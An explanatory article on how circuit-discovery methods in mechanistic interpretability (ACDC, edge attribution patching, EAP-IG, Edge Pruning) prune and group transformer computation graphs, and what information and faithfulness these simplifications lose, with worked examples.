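# Pruning and supernode grouping in neural circuit graphs: how they make the graphs readable and what they discard

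## Why the full graph of a model's computation cannot be read

Pruning and supernode grouping simplify the graphs that researchers draw of a language model's internal computation. These graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the operations inside a neural network produce its outputs. Each node is a part of the model, and each edge is the influence of one part on another. A complete graph for a single predicted word can have millions of edges, too many to read, so researchers remove the parts that matter little (pruning) and draw several similar parts as one (grouping). The result is usually called a circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation meant to account for one behaviour.

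Both steps discard information. How much they discard depends on what the nodes stand for and on how one measures the loss.

### How a transformer becomes a graph

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is a more probable continuation.

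Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. A set of weights over those tokens, called the attention pattern, determines where the information comes from. The MLP block works on each token position separately and passes that position's vector through thousands of simple units called neurons.

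*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each head and MLP block adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. At any depth, this total is the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, and every later part takes its input from it. The input to an MLP block in layer 10 can therefore be split into the original vector, the output of each head in layer 1, the output of the MLP block in layer 1, and so on. Each of these terms is an edge in the graph, so a part in layer 1 has a direct edge to layer 10 as well as to layer 2.

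The simplest graph of this kind is the component graph, whose nodes are whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers use it to study a task, meaning a family of similar prompts with a known right answer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, which makes 158 nodes with the input and the output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges between them. There are so many partly because each head has three separate inputs, two that set the attention pattern and one that supplies the content to be moved.

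### Features, transcoders and error nodes

A component graph is coarse. One MLP block takes part in almost everything the model does, so an edge from "MLP 9" to the output gives little idea of what passed along it. Single neurons are finer units, but many respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

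Researchers work around this by training a second network, a transcoder, to imitate an MLP block. The transcoder takes the block's input and computes a much longer list of numbers, often 32 times longer or more. Training forces nearly all of these numbers to be zero, and the transcoder reconstructs the block's output from the rest. Each entry in the list is a feature, a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name, such as "the word *digital*" or "a plural subject". A per-layer transcoder reconstructs only the output of the block whose input it reads. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph because a concept that several layers in a row amplify can appear once instead of once per layer.

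Features are perhaps less different from neurons than this account suggests. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared 13 public transcoders with the models they were trained on and found many features whose input and output weights closely match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, such features made up 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They also built usable graphs directly from neurons, but using neurons instead of features does not solve the size problem.

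Most feature graphs use the method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the AI company Anthropic. The method starts with a replacement model, a copy of the original model with transcoder features in place of its MLP blocks. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement built with the largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. Small errors in early layers also grow as later layers build on them.

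For any one prompt, two adjustments close this gap. Ameisen and colleagues measure the difference between each true MLP output and its reconstruction, and add it back as a fixed quantity. In the graph, this difference appears as an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nobody knows what produced it. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the scaling factors that normalise the vectors, at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. The adjusted copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The adjustments guarantee this match, so it doesn't prove that the two models work in the same way internally.

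When the attention patterns are frozen, one feature's influence on another is linear, and the edge between them equals the earlier feature's activation times a fixed weight. For example, if the earlier feature has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is 1. The total input to a feature is the sum of the edges that enter it, plus any constant terms.

The result is an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the input tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. In a joint overview from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare such graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

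The full graph omits some of the computation even before pruning. Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph does not explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the head attended to this token because "Aunt" came before it. Error nodes can hide even more. When the same researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older commercial model from Anthropic, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

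### How large the graphs are

Transcoder features are sparse, but even a short prompt activates too many for a person to read the full graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that an average of 88 of the 10 million features in their 18-layer model were active per token, and 235 of the 30 million in Claude 3.5 Haiku. At 235 features per token, a 20-token prompt has 4,700 feature nodes, which form about 11 million pairs. Edges run only from an earlier layer to a later one and never to an earlier token, which rules out roughly half of the pairs and leaves some five million possible edges. The paper likewise notes that edges can number in the millions even for short prompts. At five seconds per edge, a person would need about 290 days of continuous work to read them all.

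Longer prompts quickly make the graph harder to read. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer*, which presents their open-source library for building these graphs, that the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of features, so a prompt twice as long has about four times as many possible edges. The library therefore lets users limit how many nodes it analyses.

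With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning typically cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. For the 20-token prompt above, that would leave about 470 nodes and 10,000 edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which they consider still too much to interpret all at once.

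Graphs of smaller models can be just as crowded. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) worked with Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters. Moderate pruning left around 585 features per graph, and only much harsher pruning reduced that to between 40 and 80. They estimated that a researcher would need one to two hours to annotate one graph fully by hand. So a graph that a person can understand at a glance has usually been pruned severely, grouped, or both.

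### Ablation and faithfulness

Researchers test whether a part of the model matters by ablation, which means replacing the part's activation with another value and seeing how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the part's value on a different prompt. Zero is the riskiest choice because the model may never produce a zero at that point in normal use, so it can break down even if the part was unimportant. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that a different kind of ablation may yield a different circuit for the same model and task.

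A much-studied task shows how ablation with a second prompt works. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model should continue with "Mary". The model's score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The corrupted prompt has the same form but lacks the information that decides the answer. For example, replacing the second "John" with "Sally" makes "John" and "Mary" about equally good continuations, so the score is close to 0.

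The researchers first run the model on the corrupted prompt and store all its activations. They then run it on the clean prompt, but swap in the stored value at one edge. A sharp drop in the score means the edge carried something needed for the task. To test a whole circuit, they do this for every edge outside it at once. Each node then receives clean-run values along the edges in the circuit and corrupted values along all others. The model recomputes the "clean" values during this run, so corruption further upstream may already have altered them.

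Faithfulness expresses the outcome as a share of the full model's performance:

faithfulness = (circuit score − corrupted score) / (full-model score − corrupted score)

Suppose the full model scores 4.0 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the circuit alone scores 3.4. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.4 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.85. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and a value of 1 means it matches the full model on this measure. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of the performance with 1 to 2% of the edges, which in GPT-2 small is still 325 to 650 edges.

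Real circuits reach similar values. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which first described a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, reports an average score of 3.56 for the full model and a gap of 0.46 between model and circuit, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's score. This ratio does not subtract a corrupted score, so it is not strictly comparable with the 0.85 above.

Faithfulness also depends on the corrupted prompt. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses a corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink instead of a third person. This makes "John" the right answer and turns the score negative. If the corrupted score were −4.0 and the circuit still reached 3.4, its faithfulness would be 7.4 / 8.0, or about 0.93. The circuit's score would probably change as well, because its missing edges would now push the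 output towards the wrong name.

A higher value is not always better, either. Some attention heads make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can outperform the full model and score above 1. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore separates finding the parts that help with a task from reproducing what the model does, including its mistakes. The best value for the second aim is exactly 1.

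A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges count as outside it. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected node, even if the search method chose only one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges.

Faithfulness in this sense applies to the component graph and its tasks. For attribution graphs, researchers more often use the replacement and completeness scores, which measure how much of the computation runs through visible features rather than error nodes.

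### Deleting edges, deleting nodes, merging nodes

Deleting an edge keeps both of its nodes in the graph, so the reader still sees that they were involved, but not that one acted directly on the other. Losing a single weak edge rarely matters, but a thousand weak edges into the same node may together matter more than the one strong edge that remains. In that case, the graph makes the node's cause look simpler than it was.

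Deleting a node also removes its edges and every path that ran through it. If a feature in the middle of a chain is deleted, the features before it may seem to lead nowhere and the ones after it may seem to have no origin. In an attribution graph, the influence that came from a deleted node becomes unexplained, like the influence of the error nodes.

Merging nodes can preserve their total influence but lose the differences between them. If one feature raises a later feature by 2.0 and another lowers it by 1.5, a supernode that sums their edges shows a positive influence of 0.5 and hides their opposing effects. A supernode labelled "Texas" can also contain features that respond to quite different things in other texts. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their manual grouping probably loses information. They chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their final, simplified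 diagrams explain, because those diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but dull.

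## Removing edges one at a time by testing them: ACDC

Until 2023, researchers found circuits mostly by hand, ablating one part after another and working backwards from the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) divides this process into three steps: choosing a task with prompts and a score, choosing what counts as a node, and running ablations until only the necessary connections remain. Its algorithm, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), automates the third step on the component graph. Papers on later pruning methods usually compare them with ACDC, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

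### How the algorithm works

ACDC needs pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a measure of how far a circuit's predictions are from the full model's. The default measure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

Here P is the full model's distribution and Q is the circuit's. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical and positive otherwise. If the full model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%, and the circuit gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.19. ACDC averages this value over all prompts and proceeds as follows:

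1. Start with the full graph as the current circuit. Its divergence is 0.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges deleted earlier also carry their corrupted values.
4. Run the model and measure the divergence again.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, τ (tau), delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it. Then test the next edge.

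Suppose the current circuit has a divergence of 0.10, and corrupting one more edge raises it to 0.13. The rise is 0.03, so ACDC deletes the edge if τ is 0.05 and keeps it if τ is 0.02.

ACDC works backwards from the output, which lets it remove whole branches. Once it has removed all of a node's outgoing edges, that node can no longer affect the output. Corrupting the node's incoming edges then has no effect, so ACDC removes them too.

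ACDC can also use a task score, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but a circuit can score higher than the full model. When Conmy and colleagues maximised the logit difference in an early version, the circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, while the full model's was about 3.55. They prefer KL divergence because it is lowest when the circuit's output matches the full model's.

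### What the threshold controls

The threshold τ limits how much each deletion may worsen the circuit's match to the full model. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that usually matches less well. The trade-off is steep in one of Conmy and colleagues' test cases, in which a small four-layer transformer without MLP blocks has to predict the next variable name in the description of a Python function.

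| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference (right minus wrong name) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Circuit from earlier manual work | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |

The 34-edge circuit is easy to draw and closely resembles the one that earlier researchers proposed. However, its logit difference is negative, so on average it gives a wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The 258-edge circuit does the task, but it has over seven times as many edges.

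No value of τ is correct in itself, because how much an edge must contribute to be worth keeping depends on the task, the measure and the size of the graph. Researchers run ACDC with many values and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001, each about 2.5 times smaller than the last. They discarded any value for which another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence, then picked one of the remaining values for each model. Moving one step up or down from the chosen value changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three, so the number of edges in a published circuit depends partly on the researchers' choice of τ.

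### What ACDC recovered in GPT-2 small

ACDC's best-known result is on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges, that earlier manual work had also found all 68, and that these edges covered all five component types in the manual circuit.

The manual circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, so ACDC found about a quarter of it. The run used the task's own score (the probability of correct numbers minus that of incorrect ones) instead of the KL divergence. Conmy and colleagues also measured how well ACDC separated edges inside the manual circuit from edges outside it over the whole range of thresholds, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance (the area under the ROC curve). ACDC reached only 0.461 with the task's score, compared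 with 0.853 with the KL divergence, so the 68-edge circuit is a good result at one favourable setting.

On the John and Mary task, with τ at 0.0575, ACDC kept nine attention heads. All nine belong to the manual circuit, which has 26. With τ at 0.00398 it kept 443 of 32,923 edges, and these included several heads that the manual study had not documented. (The total is 432 higher than the 32,491 edges that Hanna and colleagues count, which is exactly three per attention head. The reason is probably that the original ACDC code also counts some bookkeeping edges, which, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), a newer library leaves out.)

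ACDC tends to miss the heads that work against the right answer. Deleting one raises the logit difference, so the deletion always passes a test based on that score. When Conmy and colleagues used the KL divergence instead, they recovered these heads only at very low thresholds, along with many other heads.

The choice of ablation matters as much as the choice of score. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC did poorly on both when it used corrupted prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. On the John and Mary task, using zeros instead of corrupted prompts lowered the area under the curve from 0.869 to 0.539. With corrupted prompts and the KL divergence, ACDC beat two older pruning methods on all three language tasks whose circuits researchers had already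 found by hand. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that these manual circuits are an imperfect standard, because they probably include some unnecessary edges and miss some important ones.

Two further results suggest that ACDC finds real structure in the model. Conmy and colleagues shuffled a trained model's weights, which destroys its behaviour, and searched the shuffled model for circuits that would reproduce the original predictions. These circuits matched the predictions much less closely than circuits from the intact model did. Other researchers used ACDC on a task that nobody had fully explained, the choice of "he" after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't". The resulting graph had an unexpected hub, an MLP block in the middle of the model acting at the word "is". The researchers then found that attention heads in the unablated model attended to the positions that the graph implied.

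### Why ACDC hides backups

ACDC handles redundancy badly because it tests each edge after earlier deletions have already changed the circuit. For example, suppose a node computes min(1, a + b), where a and b arrive along two edges. Both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. For simplicity, let the effect of a deletion be the fall in the node's output, and let τ be 0.1.

On the clean prompt, the output is min(1, 1 + 1) = 1. ACDC first tests the edge that carries a. Corrupting it gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change and ACDC deletes the edge. It then tests the edge that carries b. With both edges corrupted, the output is min(1, 0 + 0) = 0, a change of 1, so ACDC keeps the edge that carries b. The final circuit contains only b. If ACDC tests b first, the final circuit contains only a.

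Either circuit has a faithfulness of 1 but is misleading. A reader who sees only b would expect disabling b to stop the behaviour. In the full model the behaviour would continue, because a alone is enough to bring the output to 1. With ten interchangeable inputs, ACDC would delete nine.

Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with this structure and confirmed that ACDC finds only one of the two inputs. Larger models have the same kind of redundancy. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers ablate the main ones.

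The order in which ACDC tests edges is a setting that can affect the result. By default, ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones. On a task about repeated text, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order of the heads within each layer. *LAWFUL* (2026) describes a method that prunes in eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit. This makes the result less dependent on one unlucky order, but it still leaves out the backups, since a circuit without them is smaller.

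Trying more deletions does not fully solve the problem either. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse a greedy search that deletes parts as long as the circuit as a whole stays faithful. They prove that a single pass guarantees only that the search at some point reaches a circuit with at least one indispensable part, though other parts may be superfluous. Repeating the pass until no single part can be removed gives a stronger guarantee, but the number of tests can then grow with the square of the number of edges, to about a billion for GPT-2 small. Even then, a pair of parts may be superfluous. In one of their examples, two parts carry the same signal and cancel each other out, so removing one breaks the circuit but removing both changes nothing.

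### How small losses add up

Many weak edges cause a different problem. Suppose τ is 0.02 and a node adds up 100 inputs, each of which contributes 0.01 to an output of 1. Each deletion lowers the output by 0.01, which is less than τ, so ACDC deletes all 100 edges and the output falls to 0.

The same can happen with the KL divergence. The full graph starts at a divergence of 0, so the final divergence is the sum of the changes at every deletion, and it is only guaranteed to stay below τ times the number of deletions. In the Python task above, ACDC deleted about 1,100 edges with τ at 0.005, so the limit was about 5.6, which is too high to be useful. The actual divergence was 0.33, or 66 times τ. For a model with 160 million parameters, Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a τ of 0.00063 and ended with a divergence of 0.28, more than 400 times τ. A low threshold therefore does not show that a circuit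 is close to the model, and researchers also need to measure the finished circuit's divergence.

### Telling backups apart: AND, OR and ADDER edges

One way to address the redundancy problem is to test each edge in both directions. ACDC's usual test inserts corrupted values into a run on the clean prompt, which researchers call noising. Denoising does the reverse, inserting clean values into a run on the corrupted prompt to see which ones restore the answer.

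*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why noising and denoising find different things. Some nodes act like AND gates and are active only if both of their inputs are active. Corrupting either input switches such a node off, so noising finds both. Restoring only one input does nothing, because the other is still corrupted. An OR gate is active if at least one input is, as in the min(1, a + b) example. Noising one input has no effect, but restoring either one switches the node on, so denoising finds both.

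Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs each contribute separately. Both noising and denoising find all of its edges. They build one circuit by each method and label the edges by comparing the two:

- An edge found only by noising is an AND edge.
- An edge found only by denoising is an OR edge.
- An edge found by both is an ADDER edge.

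The two circuits must have about the same number of edges for the comparison to work. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the comparison will mislabel them as AND edges.

Even with equal sizes, the labels do not fit ACDC perfectly. In the min(1, a + b) example, noising keeps only b, while denoising keeps both edges. The comparison therefore labels a as an OR edge and b as an ADDER edge, although they play the same role.

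To find the backups, Chen and colleagues make a simpler change to ACDC. At each edge, they add the rise in divergence from noising to the rise from denoising and compare the sum with τ. In the example, noising a does not raise the divergence, but restoring a in the corrupted run changes the output from 0 to 1. The sum is well above τ, so ACDC keeps the edge. The same holds for b, so ACDC keeps both edges whichever it tests first.

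Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. They removed each circuit from the model and measured how badly the rest performed. They call this completeness, but it is unrelated to the completeness score for attribution graphs. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, as expected if the combined circuits include more of the backups. Repeated runs also gave more similar circuits. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's output only about as well as the ACDC originals, so a researcher who measures only faithfulness would not notice the benefit, which is a fuller list of causes.

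The labels also match what earlier work found about the heads in the John and Mary task. OR edges into a node almost always came from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that these heads are backups. AND edges usually came from heads with different functions that the receiving head needs together.

It is unclear how common backups are, because the estimate depends heavily on the search method. The combined version of ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, which would make about a third of the circuit redundant in this sense. Two other search methods found far fewer OR edges in the same model. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that other relations may exist, such as XOR, where a node is active if exactly one of two inputs is, but their comparison cannot identify them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a later paper on how further training affects circuits,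 nevertheless uses the same three types.

### What it costs to test every edge

Each test takes one forward pass, a single run of the model on all the prompts, so ACDC needs roughly one forward pass per edge, or about 32,000 for GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues took eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) to find the nine-head circuit, using a simplified graph that did not separate the three inputs of each head. On the detailed graph, runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu et al., 2024) likewise reports that ACDC often took hours per circuit, and that it recovered circuits found by hand no better than faster methods did.

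ACDC also gets slower with more prompts. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) ran it on a more varied version of the John and Mary task. On a newer GPU, ACDC took 5.2 hours with 200 prompts and 11.3 hours with 400. The resulting circuits kept about 3.4% of the edges and had divergences of 0.92 and 0.88. Guessing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69.

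Their own method, Edge Pruning, gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1, trains all the weights together, and rounds them at the end. With 200 prompts and the same number of edges, it reached a divergence of 0.25 in 46 minutes. ACDC's edge-by-edge search therefore missed much better circuits of this size.

ACDC's running time rises steeply with model size, because a larger model has more edges to test and each forward pass takes longer. CodeLlama-13B has 13 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2 small, and Bhaskar and colleagues count 3.88 million edges in it, about 120 times as many. If the time per pass grows in proportion to the parameters, the 5.2-hour run would take nearly eight years on CodeLlama-13B with the same GPU. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) avoid most of this computation by using gradients to estimate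 the effect of every edge at once. They suggest using ACDC only afterwards, on the much smaller graph that remains.

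## Scoring every edge at once: edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces ACDC's thousands of test runs with an estimate. Syed and colleagues compute a score for every edge in the component graph from three passes through the model, then keep the edges with the highest scores. The estimate is often inaccurate, and much of the later work on circuit search tries to correct or work around it.

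### How the score works

Instead of swapping in an edge's corrupted value and running the model again, EAP uses the gradient of the task score, which is the rate at which the score changes when the value on the edge changes very slightly. If the score followed a straight line all the way from the clean value to the corrupted one, the effect of the swap would be:

change in task score ≈ (corrupted value − clean value) × gradient at the clean value

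This is a first-order Taylor approximation. For example, if an edge carries 3.0 on the clean prompt and 1.0 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated change is (1.0 − 3.0) × 0.4 = −0.8 and the edge's score is 0.8. In practice edges carry vectors, so the multiplication is a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. EAP averages over many prompt pairs and ranks edges by absolute value, so an edge that pushes against the right answer can rank as high as one that supports it.

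EAP runs one forward pass on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt to get all the clean and corrupted values. A single backward pass then gives the gradient at every node's input. All edges into the same input share this gradient because the input is their sum. Each edge then needs only one dot product. In the comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues, EAP took 21 seconds on 200 prompts, while ACDC took 5.2 hours.

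EAP cannot use the KL divergence, ACDC's default measure. On the clean prompt, the unaltered model's divergence from itself is at its minimum of 0, where the gradient is also zero, so every edge would score 0. EAP therefore needs a task score, which usually requires a known right answer and a known wrong one. It also needs matched prompt pairs, which *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes are easy to generate from templates but much harder to construct for natural text or multi-step behaviour.

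### From scores to a circuit

The simplest way to prune the graph is to sort the edges by score and keep the top k. Keeping every edge that scores above a threshold gives the same result for some k, but choosing k directly sets the circuit's size in advance. Syed and colleagues report results for all values of k.

A high-scoring edge can be useless if nothing connects it to the rest of the circuit. Hanna and colleagues therefore build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step, they add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, along with the node it comes from. Every node then has a path to the output, but some may have no path from the input. They delete those nodes because they would receive only corrupted values.

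In one task, GPT-2 small has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. This clean-up removed every edge from EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges, and reduced one of 1,000 edges to 807. The other scoring methods that Hanna and colleagues tested avoided this because they gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which the task depends on.

### Why poor estimates can give a good ranking

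Syed and colleagues first tested EAP by how well it recovered circuits that researchers had already found by hand. It separated the edges inside these circuits from those outside better than ACDC on two of three tasks, and better on average. ACDC with the KL divergence did better on the third.

The scores themselves were poor estimates of the effects measured by swapping each edge's value. On Docstring, the Python variable-name task, Syed and colleagues found that a straight-line fit between scores and measured effects explained only about 27% of the variation (R² ≈ 0.27). The slope suggested that EAP typically made an edge look about twice as important as it was. For the most overrated edges, the task score changed quickly at first and then levelled off as the edge's value moved from clean to corrupted, so extending a straight line from the clean value overestimated the total change.

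EAP can still choose the right edges when its scores are inaccurate, because the selection depends only on how the scores rank the edges. Suppose four edges have true effects of 1.0, 0.6, 0.02 and 0.01, and EAP scores them 2.3, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.03. The first score is more than twice the true effect, and the last two are in the wrong order, but the two highest-scoring edges are still the two with the largest effects.

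This works when a few edges matter far more than the rest, which seems to be common. On the John and Mary task, only six edges outside the manual circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Errors do more harm near the cut-off, where edges have similar scores and a small error can change which ones are kept.

Agreement with a known circuit is also a weak test, because a circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still not work. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit with at least 90% of the nodes in the manual John and Mary circuit. Its faithfulness was 0, while the corresponding circuit for the greater-than task had a faithfulness of 0.51.

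### Flat gradients and the integrated-gradients variant

EAP fails completely on the min(1, a + b) example, in which a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. On the clean prompt, a + b = 2, well above the limit of 1. A slight change to a leaves the output at 1, so the gradient with respect to a is 0, and the same is true of b:

- score of a = |(0 − 1) × 0| = 0
- score of b = |(0 − 1) × 0| = 0

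EAP drops both edges and the circuit's output falls to 0. ACDC loses one of the two edges but at least preserves the output.

Both zeros are accurate estimates, since corrupting either edge alone leaves the output unchanged. EAP fails here because it scores each edge as if all the others will stay in place. In other cases the estimate itself is wrong. If the output is min(1, 2a), corrupting a from 1 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 1 is 0, so EAP estimates no effect.

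Hanna and colleagues address both problems with EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one:

EAP-IG score = |(corrupted value − clean value) × average gradient along the path|

These points come from blending the token vectors of the two prompts in different proportions and running the model on each blend. In the example, suppose the blending raises a and b together from 0 to 1. When both equal t, the output is min(1, 2t). The gradient with respect to a is 1 while t is below 0.5 and 0 above it, so its average is 0.5. Each edge scores |(0 − 1) × 0.5| = 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the full change in the output.

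In practice, Hanna and colleagues use five points, at t = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, so each edge would score 0.4 instead of 0.5, and EAP-IG would still keep both.

A score of 0.5 is a worse estimate of what happens when only a is corrupted, but it leads to a better circuit. Hanna and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's total estimation error was barely smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the ranking by measured effects. But it did better among roughly the top 50 edges, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) likewise warns that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

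The gain varied widely by task. When the model had to name the country of a given capital, EAP-IG's faithfulness was at least 0.2 higher at every circuit size. On the John and Mary task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on measured effects quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG does not have this weakness when it uses the KL divergence instead, which is possible because the gradient is no longer zero on blended prompts.

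With five points, EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP but is still far faster than testing every edge. Hanna and colleagues also tried a simpler version that averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts. In the min(1, a + b) example, these gradients are 0 and 1, so the average is again 0.5. EAP-IG beat this version on only one of the six tasks, so most of the benefit seems to come from not relying on the clean prompt alone.

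### Correcting the estimate

Another approach keeps the gradient at a single point but also accounts for the curve. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which depends on how the gradient itself changes. For a single number, the corrected estimate is:

change ≈ gradient × d + ½ × second derivative × d²

Here d is the corrupted value minus the clean value. Suppose the task score is a², and a falls from 1 (clean) to 0 (corrupted). The gradient at the clean value is 2 and d is −1, so the uncorrected estimate is −2, twice the true change of −1. The second derivative is also 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, and the corrected estimate is exactly −1.

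Zhang and Wang apply this to whole components, such as attention heads, rather than to edges. They find that most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the change, and very little from the curvature of the component's own function. Corrections based only on the component made the estimates worse, with errors above 750%. Their method needs one additional backward pass per component. A version that splits the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

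They also use the size of the correction to judge the original estimate, which is probably sound if the correction is comparatively small but may even have the wrong sign if the two are about equal. Researchers can therefore score everything with little compute and correct only the doubtful cases. However, a single correction cannot help with min(1, 2a), because at a = 1 the second derivative is zero too.

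### Learning which edges to keep

Scores for individual edges cannot fully capture how edges work together. The Edge Pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues avoids this problem by training a weight, or mask, for every edge at the same time. An edge with mask z passes on a blend of its two values:

value passed on = z × clean value + (1 − z) × corrupted value

The edge is intact at z = 1 and fully corrupted at z = 0. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights. It minimises the KL divergence from the full model plus a penalty that pushes the number of remaining edges towards a target. Random noise in the masks during training helps move them close to 0 or 1, so rounding them at the end changes little.

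On the 200 prompts of the varied John and Mary task, EAP's divergence was 3.47, compared with 0.92 for ACDC and 0.25 for Edge Pruning. EAP did not improve with more data. With 100,000 prompts, its divergence was 3.78 and it took 3.4 hours. Edge Pruning reached 0.20 in 51 minutes, because its running time depends mainly on the number of training steps. Edge Pruning also found a circuit that was as faithful as an ACDC circuit but had about 2.65 times fewer edges.

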